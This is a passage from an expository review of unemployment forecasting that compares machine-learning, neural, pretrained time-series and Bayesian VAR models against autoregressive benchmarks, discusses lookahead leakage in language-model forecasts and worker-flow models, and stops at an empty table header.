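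Kernel ridge did well in the 46-model study, but in the new test its errors were about 30% larger than the AR's even before the pandemic. Different inputs probably explain the gap. In the earlier study, the kernel compared months using a few lags and factors. In the new test, it apparently compared quarters using the whole panel, with several lags and moving averages of each series, probably more than a thousand numbers in all. With that many inputs, irrelevant differences can outweigh the relevant ones, and no past quarter looks much like the present.

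From 2022 to 2025, almost every method did worse than the AR at forecasting one and two quarters ahead. Unemployment stayed between about 3.5% and 4.2%, but the rise in interest rates and weak industrial data looked like the start of earlier recessions. Ordinary boosting forecast a large increase in unemployment that never came, and LGB+ forecast a smaller one. Many of the predictors that had helped LGB+ before the pandemic made its two-quarter forecasts worse.

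Goulet Coulombe attributes the extreme ratios partly to a breakdown of the AR benchmark, but larger benchmark errors would lower the ratios. A ratio of 2.91 is easier to explain if the AR's errors were very small, as one would expect while unemployment hardly moved, so that one false alarm could make a model's error almost three times as large. The later period has only 13 quarters, too few to rank the methods. It does show that when the usual signs of a recession appear without one, a model trained on only seven recessions forecasts worse than an autoregression that ignores those signs. The professional forecasters, who could judge whether the signs still pointed to a recession, had half the AR's error at four quarters.

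## A neural network with 130 predictors tested one month ahead

In the 46-model study, nonlinear methods did best at horizons of nine months or more. Chi and colleagues instead built a neural network to forecast next month's change in unemployment from 130 monthly series in the FRED-MD family. The network needed a strong penalty on its weights to forecast well, and its nonlinearity barely improved its forecasts.

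### Forecasting a range of outcomes

The network forecasts seven percentiles of next month's change in unemployment, from the 5th to the 95th. The change has a 95% chance of staying below its 95th percentile, so the forecast of that percentile measures the risk of a sharp rise. A central bank may care more about that risk than about the most likely outcome.

Squared error can't score these forecasts, because it rewards forecasts of the mean. Chi and colleagues used quantile loss. If y is the actual change and q is the forecast of quantile τ, the loss is

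L = τ(y − q) if y is at or above q

L = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

Suppose the forecast of the 95th percentile is a rise of 0.3 percentage points. If unemployment rises by 0.5 points, the loss is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. If it doesn't change, the loss is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. Raising the forecast by 0.01 adds 0.0005 to the loss in every month when the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts 0.0095 in every month when the outcome is above it. These changes cancel out when outcomes fall below the forecast 19 times as often as above it, or 95% of the time.

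At the 95th percentile, this loss penalizes a false alarm much less than a missed rise in unemployment. Raising the forecast from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the loss by 0.015 if unemployment doesn't change but reduces it by 0.185 if unemployment rises by 0.5. If these are the only two outcomes, the higher forecast has a lower expected loss whenever the rise has more than a 7.5% chance. At the median, the loss is symmetric and equals half the absolute error.

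### From a constant forecast to a near-perfect fit

The network's hidden units transform their weighted sums x with a function called a leaky ReLU:

a(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and αx if x < 0

The unit outputs zero for negative sums when α = 0 and leaves x unchanged when α = 1, in which case the whole network becomes a linear equation. Chi and colleagues tried networks with up to two hidden layers of two, four or eight units. The largest has 1,129 weights, but the first training window, from February 1960 to January 1980, has only 240 months, so they added a ridge penalty of strength λ.

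They refitted the network every month on an expanding window. They chose its settings using forecasts for 1980 to 1999 as validation data, then kept those settings fixed for the test from 2000 onwards.

A deep network with a heavy penalty can be as restrained as a small one with a light penalty, so neither its size nor its λ alone measures how freely it can fit the data. Chi and colleagues defined a complexity index as

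r = variance of the fitted forecasts / variance with no penalty

They computed both variances on the first training window. At r = 0 the penalty removes all the predictors, and the forecast is the same every month. At r = 1 there is no penalty, and the forecasts fit the training data almost perfectly. For least squares, R-squared is the variance of the fitted values divided by the variance of the target, so the index roughly measures in-sample fit.

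A model with 130 predictors can easily fit its training data well. Even if all the predictors were pure noise, an ordinary regression on the first training window would have an R-squared of about 0.55, and the network's hidden layers can fit the remaining variation.

The benchmark is the constant forecast (r = 0), which is the past value of each percentile, updated every month. Chi and colleagues divided all losses by τ(1 − τ) to make the percentiles easier to compare. On this scale, the constant forecast has a test loss of 54.04 at the median and 95.59 at the 95th percentile. The table shows how much the loss changes as the models become more complex. The linear model is the same network with α fixed at 1.

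| Complexity | Network, median | Linear, median | Network, 95th percentile | Linear, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.52 | −2.32 | −16.59 | −25.64 |
| 0.2 | −3.16 | −3.80 | −27.46 | −26.98 |
| 0.3 | −1.87 | −3.00 | −27.19 | −28.23 |
| 0.5 | +1.55 | +1.23 | −19.63 | −23.15 |
| 0.7 | +6.48 | +4.52 | +5.07 | −2.68 |
| 1.0 | +27.20 | +7.14 | +28.56 | +27.09 |

At a complexity of 0.2, the network's loss is 29% lower than the constant forecast's at the 95th percentile and 6% lower at the median. Without a penalty, the network's loss is 30% higher than the constant forecast's at the 95th percentile and 50% higher at the median. The network without a penalty fits the training data best but is the worst of those in the table at forecasting new data, and it does worse than the constant forecast, which uses none of the 130 predictors.

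Some of these results are more certain than others. The 50% deterioration at the median is 5.5 standard errors from zero, and the 29% improvement at the 95th percentile is 2.2. The 6% improvement at the median is only 1.2, so it could easily be luck.

The predictors contain more information about sharp rises in unemployment than about sharp falls. At the 5th percentile, the best version of the network lowers the loss by 6%, and the version without a penalty raises it by 82%. Chi and colleagues found that forecasts of the upper percentiles moved a lot over the business cycle, while those of the lower percentiles stayed fairly flat.

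April 2020 seems to have had surprisingly little effect on these losses. Unemployment jumped 10.4 points that month. Even in a test of about 300 months, that should add roughly 0.67 points to the scaled loss at the 95th percentile but only 0.07 at the median, making the constant forecast's loss at the 95th percentile about three times its loss at the median. The actual ratio is 1.77, the same as in 1980 to 1999. Chi and colleagues may have capped or removed extreme values when they normalised the data, though they don't describe doing so. If they did, the results describe the risk of an ordinary recession better than the risk of another pandemic.

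### The linear version

The linear model forecasts about as well as the network when both have a suitable penalty. At a complexity of 0.2, the linear model reduces the loss at the 95th percentile by 26.98 and the network reduces it by 27.46. This difference is far smaller than the standard error of about 12 on each figure.

A forecaster in 2000 would probably have done better with the linear model. At the 95th percentile, the complexities that performed slightly better on the validation data were 0.1 for the network and 0.2 for the linear model. With those choices, the test loss fell by 17% for the network and 28% for the linear model. The network achieves its larger gain of 29% only if the forecaster chooses its complexity after seeing the test results.

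Without a penalty, the linear model also does much less harm than the network at the median, raising the loss by 13% compared with 50%. The linear result is close to the increase of about 10% that the k/T rule implies for 130 coefficients. The network probably does much worse because it has more weights.

Chi and colleagues repeated the comparison for the change in unemployment over the next 12 months and for next month's growth in industrial production. The models showed a changing risk of large rises in unemployment and of large falls in production. In both cases, the linear and nonlinear forecasts looked nearly identical. But Chi and colleagues published these checks as charts, without losses, so it's hard to tell how large the differences were.

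The procedure could also select a linear network, because the possible settings included α = 1 and zero hidden layers. Swanson and White's network could be linear too, and it never used a hidden unit to forecast unemployment one quarter ahead. Chi and colleagues consider their result genuine because the procedure could choose a nonlinear design if it helped in validation. However, they don't report which designs it selected, and each complexity level in the table represents one of many possible designs. They found that a search over all the designs gave very similar results.

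### What a constant benchmark can show

The constant forecast is a much weaker benchmark than an AR because it ignores the latest data. At the median it is almost the same as a random-walk (no-change) forecast, since the median monthly change in unemployment is close to zero. The best network's average absolute error was therefore about 6% lower than that of a no-change forecast. A model using only past unemployment might have done as well. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, a linear model of past unemployment had an RMSE 11% below the random walk's one month ahead, though that test covered a different period and used a different error measure.

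An AR might use information that the network lacks. The network has one input for each of its 130 series, so it apparently uses only the latest value of each. An AR can use several past changes in unemployment, which help distinguish a steady rise from a single noisy month.

A constant 95th percentile is an even weaker benchmark, because it implies the same risk in a boom as in a recession. A much simpler model could raise this percentile whenever unemployment has recently risen or become more volatile. The gain of up to 29% therefore shows that the risk is predictable, but not that predicting it requires 130 series.

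Chi and colleagues found a variable upper tail and a stable lower one, a pattern that a symmetric distribution can also produce. Suppose that in ordinary months the change in unemployment is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are then −0.25 and 0.25. In a recession the mean might rise to 0.15 and the standard deviation to 0.25, which would move the percentiles to −0.26 and 0.56. The upper percentile more than doubles, while the lower one hardly moves because the higher mean offsets the wider spread.

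Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2024), in *Capturing Macro‐Economic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, showed that this mechanism works for output growth. They used vector autoregressions whose shocks vary in size over time. One period ahead, the forecast distributions were symmetric, yet the risk of bad outcomes varied more than the chance of good ones. In the working-paper version, they reported that these models estimated tail risks about as well as quantile regressions and made somewhat better point forecasts. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) extends the idea to a large panel of series, in which a few common factors with changing volatility generate most of the asymmetry. Either model would be a harder benchmark for the network than a constant.

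Chi and colleagues also used revised data and ignored publication delays, as they acknowledge. This could inflate the gains of both the network and the linear model over the constant forecast. It matters less for comparing the network with the linear model, because both use the same data.

### Why studies disagree about nonlinearity

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues called nonlinearity "the true game changer", while Chi and colleagues found that it added little. Most of this disagreement disappears when we compare their unemployment forecasts at the same horizon. In Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' 46-model study, the nonlinear factor models were clearly better than the linear ones at 12 months but not at one month, the horizon that Chi and colleagues measured most carefully.

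*Bayesian Recurrent Neural Network Models for Forecasting and Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatial-Temporal Data* (2017) cites two studies from 2005 that found the same pattern. In those studies, linear models forecast unemployment well at short horizons, and nonlinear models were generally more accurate at longer ones. The 2017 paper's own network forecast unemployment in Midwestern states and seemed most accurate during the recovery from the 2008 recession.

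The horizon may matter because a surge in jobless claims points to higher unemployment next month, but a year ahead it could mean either a further increase or a recovery. A linear model has to use the same slope for both cases.

In an apparent exception, all four of Cook and Smalter Hall's neural networks beat the benchmarks at short horizons. But the networks probably had more recent unemployment data than the professional forecasters, which would help most at those horizons.

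The 12-month check by Chi and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the 46-model study, although a chart could easily hide the difference. In the 46-model study, the linear factor model had a 12-month RMSE of about 0.95 percentage points, and the random forest had one of 0.86. The two models' forecasts could differ by as little as 0.09 points and still produce this gap. If the differences between the forecasts were unrelated to the forest's errors, they would typically be about 0.4 points, which would still be hard to see on a chart scaled to include the pandemic.

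The benchmark strongly affects how large the gains look, but it can't explain the disagreement. We measure the value of nonlinearity by subtracting the linear model's loss from the nonlinear model's, which cancels out the benchmark. The benchmark is a problem only when a study gives the network more data than the linear model. *Learning Probability Distributions in Macroeconomics and Finance* (2022), for example, compares a recurrent network using 216 quarterly series with a much smaller vector autoregression, for forecasts up to six quarters ahead. Any advantage of the network could come from the extra series.

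The target doesn't explain it either. One month ahead, both studies forecast the monthly change in unemployment. At 12 months, one used the total change and the other the average monthly change, which differ only in scale.

The choice of loss is also unlikely to explain the typical forecast. Quantile loss at the median is proportional to absolute error, and nonlinear factor models kept their advantage when Goulet Coulombe and colleagues switched to absolute errors. But squared error can cause problems in a sample that includes the pandemic. When Chi and colleagues fitted a model by minimising squared error, its forecasts became erratic after the outbreak, while the quantile forecasts remained stable. The 46-model study avoided this problem because its sample ended in 2017.

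The loss function may matter more in the tails. A linear quantile model has a separate slope for each percentile, so it can raise the 95th percentile sharply in a recession and leave the 5th almost unchanged. The linear model of Chi and colleagues therefore already captures some of the asymmetry that a linear model of the mean would miss, which leaves less for hidden units to add.

Nonlinear methods can also forecast one tail of the distribution well and the other badly. *Forecasting US Inflation Using Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2022) tested Gaussian-process models, which are close relatives of kernel ridge regression. They were much better at forecasting unusually low inflation than unusually high inflation. Before 2011, most of them were less accurate in the upper tail than a trend-plus-noise model like the one Stock and Watson used as a benchmark. These results cover only inflation,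 but they show why an average effect of nonlinearity can be misleading.

At the 95th percentile, the linear model also did as well as the network in 1980 to 1999, reducing the loss by up to 23%, compared with 20% for the network, so different sample periods don't explain the one-month results. For longer horizons, the evidence comes from the last 20 years of the 46-model study, when nonlinearity raised R² by an estimated 20 percentage points under average economic conditions, compared with 9 points over the full test. These R² figures pool five variables, but they show no sign that the benefit faded after the 1980s. Neither covers the pandemic or the years after it.

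The type of model is the most plausible remaining explanation for any disagreement at 12 months. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues gave their forests and kernels a few factors and lags. Chi and colleagues gave a small network all 130 series, so it had to learn to condense them and to use them nonlinearly at the same time. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also got smaller gains for real activity from boosted trees and neural networks, which suggests that the method matters.

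In the 46-model study, the best penalised linear regression had an RMSE ratio of 0.91 at 12 months, clearly worse than the 0.81 to 0.85 of the random forests and kernel methods that used factors. A poor choice of linear model for comparison therefore does not explain the 12-month gains. Testing the network of Chi and colleagues at 12 months with the same factors and lags could show whether the network or its inputs made the difference.

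## Pretrained forecasting models tested on real-time data

Almost all the models so far learned only from US data, which contain few recessions. A pretrained forecasting model first learns from a very large number of other series, then forecasts unemployment with little or no refitting. This could ease the shortage of data, but it also makes historical tests hard to trust, because the outcomes may be in the model's training data. In a 2026 test that used original data vintages, the best pretrained model's errors were 19% smaller than an AR(1)'s one month ahead. A linear model did just as well, and the gains over the AR(1) were gone by six months ahead.

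### How a pretrained model forecasts

Pretraining teaches a neural network to continue a series. An algorithm cuts a series at some date, has the network forecast the later part from the earlier part, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with a vast number of series, such as electricity use, road traffic and retail sales. To forecast unemployment, a researcher feeds past rates into the finished network:

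ûₜ₊₁, …, ûₜ₊ₕ = f(u₁, …, uₜ; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. An AR model estimates its coefficients from the history of unemployment, whereas θ is already fixed and the history serves only as input. If unemployment behaves like the series used in pretraining, the forecast can have little estimation error even though the network has millions of weights. If it behaves differently, the unemployment data will not correct the weights.

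Many of these models borrow their design from language models. Amazon's original Chronos rounds each value of a series to one of a fixed number of levels, then predicts the next level as a language model predicts the next word. Its successor, Chronos-2, has about 120 million weights. It takes stretches of consecutive values instead of rounded levels, forecasts several percentiles at once, and can use related series alongside the target. The related series seem to improve accuracy a lot. *Chronos-2* (2026) tested the model on the components of German consumer prices. When given each component alone, the model only matched standard statistical methods, but its forecasts were much more accurate when it was given the components together.

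### When the outcomes are in the training data

If a researcher tests a model released in 2025 on the 2008 recession, the model's weights may already reflect what happened, even if the input excludes all data after 2007. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar tested six pretrained models on 120 FRED-MD series. Three of the six had been trained on a large part of FRED-MD.

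Retraining pretrained models on the data available at each forecast date would take a great deal of computing power, so Carriero and colleagues instead gave linear models the same hindsight. They estimated two linear models once on data up to December 2022, then tested them on 1985 to 2019. Without hindsight, these models had been about as accurate as the best pretrained ones, but with it they beat the autoregressive benchmark for most series and horizons and were clearly better than the pretrained models.

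This experiment shows how much hindsight can help a forecast, but it probably overstates how much hindsight helped the pretrained models. The linear models learned only from the series they were forecasting, so their improvement was just in-sample fit. Those series are a tiny part of the data used in pretraining.

### Language models and past unemployment

General-purpose language models have an even more obvious problem, because their training text includes decades of news about unemployment. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, without internet access, for the US unemployment rate in each quarter since the 1940s, and averaged ten answers per quarter. The RMSE was 0.67 percentage points for the 1940s, 0.27 for the 1970s, 0.12 for the 1980s and 0.07 for the 2010s. The median professional forecaster in Cook and Smalter Hall's test missed the current quarter's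 rate by 0.10 points on average, so a language model tested on the 2010s could beat the professionals by recalling the rates instead of forecasting them.

Researchers often try to prevent this by telling the model to ignore anything it learned about later periods. Crane and colleagues tested such an instruction on GDP growth. They asked for the first published figure for quarter t and told the model not to use data from later quarters. They then compared two quantities:

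εₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

ωₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − (professional forecast of yₜ₊₁ made in quarter t)

Here εₜ is the error in the model's answer and ωₜ₊₁ is unexpected growth in the next quarter. If the instruction worked, unexpected growth should not help explain the error. But it did once Crane and colleagues controlled for current growth, past growth and the professional forecast. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each point of unexpected growth in the next quarter went with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the current quarter (standard error 0.04). Without the controls there was no significant relation, and they call the evidence preliminary.

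In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that language models often reproduced economic figures from before their training cutoff almost exactly, according to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). Neither masking the data nor instructing the models to respect a historical date prevented this.

Crane and colleagues also asked the model to forecast as if it were the middle of the previous quarter. For four indicators including unemployment, its errors from 1995 to 2019 were generally similar to those of professional forecasters or somewhat smaller. They were only modestly larger than when the model could use everything it had learned. If the model had ignored what it knew about later outcomes, the difference should have been much larger.

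The model's errors about publication dates were another source of leakage. When prompted for the latest figure available on a given day, it was rarely wrong for unemployment, which almost always comes out on a Friday early in the month. But on 20% of days, it usually gave an unreleased figure for at least one of 13 indicators. A model with several predictors would therefore often use data that no forecaster had at the time.

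The best check is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) did this for US inflation in *ChatMacro*. ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past inflation were about as good as existing benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were mostly inaccurate and out of date. The same may not hold for unemployment, but the recall results give no reason to expect unemployment forecasts to be less affected.

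Historical comparisons are hard to interpret when a pretrained model may have seen the outcomes in training. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o imitate the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters over 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025, with unemployment as one of four targets. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, after most of these rounds had taken place. Good unemployment forecasts for those earlier rounds could partly reflect recall of the actual figures.

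### Testing on data newer than the model

A researcher can avoid testing a model on outcomes it has memorised by using only data from after its release. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this with language models that search the web, recording their estimates before each official data release. *Large Language Models* (2024) sets out the general principle that a researcher who doesn't know a model's training data needs some guarantee about it before average accuracy is meaningful.

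The drawback is that very little new data exists. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared pretrained and classical models on 101 monthly series from FRED-MD, forecasting January 2025 to June 2026 from data that ended in December 2024. Two of the pretrained models came out during that period, so the fairest comparison starts in November 2025. AutoARIMA, the automatic linear method that did badly in Gogas's test, was the most accurate over those eight months, with an average scaled error of 0.722. Google's TimesFM-3 had an average scaled error of 0.857 and beat only the naive benchmarks.

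All these forecasts started from a single date, so one unusual year could determine the ranking. The test also required complete series, so the 101 series probably did not include the unemployment rate, which has no figure for October 2025. Unemployment figures are published monthly, so a real-time test as long as the tests in earlier sections would take decades.

### MACROCAST

Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST, a small pretrained model that can be tested on past data because its training data at each forecast date contain nothing published later. It has about one million weights, few enough to refit the model for every data vintage.

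MACROCAST is a recurrent network, which reads a series one month at a time and updates a summary of what came before:

Hₜ = A(xₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)xₜ

Here xₜ is the new observation and Hₜ is the updated summary, from which the network computes its forecasts. A and B depend on the new observation, so the network can keep more of the past in some months than in others.

Pretraining used about ten million artificial series and no economic data. Some series had trends and seasonal patterns, while others had sudden breaks, spikes or a tendency to return to a mean. Pretraining took about 28 hours on one graphics processor, and Carriero and colleagues had to do it only once.

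They then adapted the network to the US economy for each monthly vintage. They estimated vector autoregressions, factor models and simple autoregressions on the vintage and used these models to simulate artificial histories of the whole dataset. They made other histories by cutting the vintage into blocks of two to eight years and joining the blocks in random order. Together, the two methods produced 2,100 histories of 400 months each. Training the network on random pieces of these histories took nine minutes, so repeating it for every vintage was practical.

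Training a network with a million weights requires simulations because a single vintage is far too short. The simulations also limit what the network can learn, because more than half of the simulated histories come from linear models, for which the best forecast is linear. The network can therefore learn nonlinear patterns specific to unemployment only from the reshuffled blocks.

A little hindsight remains because Carriero and colleagues took the list of usable series and the transformation for each from research based on the full sample. They consider this minor, and it is hard to see how it could have revealed the path of unemployment.

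### A Bayesian vector autoregression as the linear rival

The strongest linear competitor was a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR). With 120 series and six lags, its unemployment equation has 6 × 120 + 1 = 721 coefficients. The first vintages had fewer than 500 months of data, so least squares would have no unique solution.

The Bayesian version starts with a prior, a distribution for each coefficient before looking at the data. For a series that the forecaster has already converted to changes, the prior is usually centred on zero. In the standard form, the coefficient on series j at lag l has a prior variance of

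(λ/l)² × σᵤ²/σⱼ²

where σᵤ and σⱼ measure the size of the typical shocks to unemployment and to series j, which puts all series on the same scale. The setting λ controls how far the coefficients can move from zero. Dividing by l reflects the belief that older data usually matter less.

The estimate is a compromise between the prior and the data. Suppose λ is 0.1, the two series have shocks of the same size, and the data alone would give a coefficient of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.1. At lag 1 the prior and the data are equally precise, so the estimate is halfway between zero and 0.30, or 0.15. At lag 6 the prior's standard deviation is 0.1/6 = 0.017, and the estimate shrinks to 0.008. This calculation treats each coefficient separately, which is exact only if the predictors are uncorrelated. The result resembles ridge regression with a heavier penalty on coefficients at longer lags.

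Carriero and colleagues chose λ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which measures how well the model would have predicted each month from the months before it. A loose prior that only fits the past therefore scores badly.

### The results for unemployment

The test covered vintages from August 1999 to December 2024 and left out forecasts for January to June 2020. Carriero and colleagues scored the forecasts against the data as published about six months after the month being forecast. A vintage contains data only up to the previous month, so h = 0 is the first month with no published rate, and h = 1 is the month after that. The table gives RMSEs for the monthly change in unemployment as ratios to the RMSE of an AR(1).

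| Horizon | BVAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0.834 | 1.011 | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.951 |
| h = 1 | 0.814 | 0.938 | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.958 |
| h = 3 | 0.969 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.029 | 0.980 |
| h = 6 | 1.002 | 0.994 | 1.007 | 1.052 | 0.992 |
| h = 9 | 1.035 | 1.013 | 1.026 | 1.079 | 1.001 |
| h = 12 | 1.046 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.036 | 1.001 |

At one month, the BVAR and Chronos-2 are nearly tied, at 0.814 and 0.811. By three months the best gain is about 3%, and from six months on no model is more than 1% better than the AR(1). MACROCAST has the smallest gains at one month but never does noticeably worse than the benchmark.

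Chronos-2 matched the BVAR without estimating any coefficients on US unemployment data, which is impressive if it didn't benefit from hindsight. Amazon released the model after the test period had ended, so its training data could include the outcomes. A model that had memorised the unemployment rate should forecast as accurately 12 months ahead as one month ahead, but Chronos-2 was less accurate at 12 months. Hindsight could still have helped in a subtler way, because its developers' choices and training data may reflect how economies behaved after 1999.

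The one-month gains of the BVAR and Chronos-2 are significant at the 5% level, but they may depend heavily on the second half of 2020, which the test includes. The unemployment rate fell from 11.0% in June to 6.9% in October, including a drop of 1.8 points in August. If the typical monthly change is otherwise about 0.15 points, those four months account for about 43% of the sum of squared changes in the test. If the AR(1) forecast roughly no change for August and another model forecast a fall of 0.8 points, that month alone would make the other model's overall RMSE about 10% lower.

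August 2020 can't be the whole explanation, because a gain from a single month gives a Diebold-Mariano statistic of only about 1. At long horizons those months have the opposite effect. Nobody could have forecast the August drop a year earlier, so it adds the same large error to every model's forecasts and moves the ratios towards 1.

MACROCAST's advantage also varied over time. Carriero and colleagues plotted its RMSE ratio over a moving 12-month window and found that its unemployment forecasts were well ahead around the 2008–09 crisis but behind from 2022 to 2024. LGB+ and most of its rivals were also less accurate than an autoregression in those later years.

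Payroll employment was much easier to forecast. MACROCAST's ratio was 0.747 at one month, 0.851 at three, 0.849 at six and 0.900 at twelve, better than every other model's at each horizon. The BVAR's ratio rose from 0.855 at one month to 1.042 at twelve. Payrolls are more predictable because their growth tends to persist for many months, while much of the monthly movement in unemployment is survey noise. MACROCAST's success with payrolls is therefore weak evidence that it can forecast unemployment.

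### Is AR(1) too weak a benchmark?

An AR(1) is a poor description of monthly changes in unemployment because the latest change is one of the least useful. If we average the two equations of Xiao and colleagues' threshold model, weighting each by its share of the months, the coefficients on the six latest changes are

−0.02, 0.19, 0.14, 0.17, 0.08, 0.04

Most of the information is in the changes from two to four months back, which an AR(1) leaves out. If these were the true coefficients, an AR(1) would have a slope of 0.10 and an R-squared of 1%, so its forecasts would barely differ from a constant. An AR with six lags would have an R-squared of 14% and an RMSE about 7% below the AR(1)'s, both one and two months past the latest data.

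Longer lags could therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the BVAR's advantage at short horizons, and possibly more. Xiao and colleagues tested a seasonal linear model that used only past unemployment. Its RMSE at one month was 11% below the random walk's, while an AR(1)'s would have been almost the same as the random walk's. However, that test used revised data and ended in 2019, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

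The factor model's results are a reason for caution. It could also use several past changes in unemployment, with the number set by the Schwarz criterion, but it was slightly worse than the AR(1) at h = 0 and only 6% better at h = 1. Errors in estimating the effects of up to eight factors may have offset the benefit of longer lags, or the criterion may have selected too few lags.

Carriero and colleagues report no autoregression with more lags than an AR(1), so their test can't separate the benefit of using 120 series from that of using six lags. The same problem applies to Chronos-2, which uses a long history of unemployment. Its 19% gain over an AR(1) might be closer to 10% over an AR(6). MACROCAST's gains of 4 to 5% at the two shortest horizons are smaller than we would expect from adding five lags to the benchmark.

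### A single month's change or the whole year's

The 46-model study found that nonlinear methods with factors reduced the 12-month error by 15 to 20%, while here no model gains more than 1%. The results may not conflict, because the studies forecast different things. In the MACROCAST test, the target at h = 12 is the change in that one month:

uₜ₊₁₂ − uₜ₊₁₁

In the 46-model study, it is the average change over the whole horizon, which is equivalent to

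uₜ₊₁₂ − uₜ

The change in one distant month is mostly noise, even when the direction of unemployment over the year is fairly predictable. Suppose each monthly change is the sum of a drift that stays the same all year and an independent shock with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The drift differs from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. One forecaster knows the drift and another always forecasts no change. For a single month, their RMSE ratio is

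√[0.15² / (0.15² + 0.03²)] = 0.98

Over 12 months the drift adds up to 12 times its monthly size, while the independent shocks partly cancel out and grow only by a factor of √12. The ratio is then

√[12 × 0.15² / (12 × 0.15² + 12² × 0.03²)] = 0.82

The same knowledge improves the forecast by 2% with one target and 18% with the other. Survey noise widens the gap further, because an unusually high estimate in one month raises that month's change and lowers the next month's, but affects the change over the year only if it falls in the first or last month.

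A ratio of 0.98 would also be hard to detect. With about 300 forecasts, the Diebold-Mariano statistic would average only about 1.7, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss the gain nearly half the time. The months after June 2020 weaken the test further. The long-horizon results in the table therefore don't rule out useful forecasts of unemployment a year ahead, but they don't provide evidence for them either, since most of the ratios from six months onwards are above 1.

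The short-horizon gains would only slightly improve a forecast for the whole year. If the BVAR's gains at h = 0 and h = 1 carried over in full but it matched the AR(1) in all later months, its 12-month RMSE would fall by only about 2%. Carriero and colleagues could test this with their existing forecasts, which cover every month up to h = 12. They could add up 12 monthly forecasts to get a forecast of the total change and score it in the same way.

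Their earlier study comes closer to such a test because it forecast the level of unemployment, which is equivalent to forecasting the total change. Carriero and colleagues didn't report unemployment separately in that comparison, but they grouped series by persistence, and the unemployment rate is among the most persistent. For such series, the pretrained models' 12-month RMSE ratios rose towards 1 or above it. Moirai and TimesFM did worst, while the original Chronos and the linear models did better. The pretrained models did no better than this even though some of them had trained on the same data.

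The best long-horizon result for a pretrained model comes from Goulet Coulombe's test of LGB+. In that test, TabPFN beat an autoregression by 28% at four quarters ahead from 2007 to 2019, but it lost that advantage from 2022 to 2025. TabPFN can't have memorised US unemployment because it was trained on artificial datasets.

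## When jobless claims, worker flows and internet searches improve the forecast

In the MACROCAST test, a linear model with 120 series matched the best pretrained model in forecasting one month ahead. A few well-chosen series might do as well with far fewer coefficients to estimate. The main candidates are new claims for unemployment benefits, the rates at which workers lose and find jobs, and internet searches for work. These series have helped most in estimating unemployment for the current month or quarter. The gains in US data are smaller and less reliable for forecasts a year ahead.

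To improve the forecast, a new predictor has to contain information that past unemployment lacks and be available early enough to use. Past inflation largely lacks such information. A high correlation with unemployment doesn't show that a predictor has it. *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting unemployment* (D'Amuri and Marcucci, 2012) reports correlations with the US unemployment rate of more than 0.90 for an index of Google job searches and 0.83 to 0.88 for jobless claims. But last month's unemployment rate is even more highly correlated with this month's, and every autoregression already uses it.

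The predictor must also reduce the forecast error by more than estimating its coefficient increases it. If the predictor would remove a share r of the AR's squared error with a known coefficient, the net gain is about r − 1/T by the k/T rule. With 600 months of data, r must exceed only 0.17%. Google's search data start in January 2004, so a forecaster in January 2008 had 48 months of data and needed an r above 2.1%.

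### How worker flows move unemployment

Let s be the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month, and f the share of unemployed people who find a job or stop looking. If the labour force stays the same size, then

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + s(1 − uₜ) − f uₜ

Unemployment stops changing when inflows equal outflows, or s(1 − u) = fu. Solving for u gives the steady state

u* = s/(s + f)

Subtracting u* from both sides of the first equation gives

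uₜ₊₁ − u* = (1 − s − f)(uₜ − u*)

so unemployment closes a share s + f of the remaining gap each month.

Suppose the monthly separation rate s is 0.02 and the job-finding rate f is 0.30, with unemployment steady at 6.25%. Hiring then slows and f falls to 0.25. The steady state rises to 0.02/0.27 = 7.41%, but unemployment reaches only 6.56% after one month, 6.79% after two and 6.96% after three. After the first month, a forecaster who knows the new value of f can predict the next rate, 6.79%. An autoregressive model of changes in unemployment, with a slope of 0.3, would predict 6.66% because it uses only the first month's rise of 0.31 points.

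Barnichon and Nekarda calculated the outflow rate f from the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks. Suppose 7.0 million people were unemployed last month and 7.1 million are unemployed now, 2.2 million of them for less than five weeks. The other 4.9 million were already unemployed last month, so 30% of last month's 7.0 million have left unemployment. They then solved for the inflow rate s that makes the equation produce the current unemployment rate. Their version of the equation is in continuous time, so people can lose and find jobs at any moment in the month.

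In the US, unemployment closes 90% of the gap to its steady state in about four months on average. Today's flows are therefore of little use for forecasting unemployment a year ahead unless the forecaster can also predict how they will change. Barnichon and Nekarda predicted the flows with a vector autoregression that also used jobless claims and an index of job vacancies. They refitted it on the latest 15 years of data because that window gave more accurate forecasts than 10 or 20 years.

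### The flow model against forecasters and time-series models

Barnichon and Nekarda compared their flow model with the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), the Greenbook (the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings) and an ARIMA model of unemployment. In each comparison, they matched the date of the latest unemployment figures and used original vintages of the household survey. The table gives the flow model's RMSE divided by the RMSE of each alternative.

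| Rival and period | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
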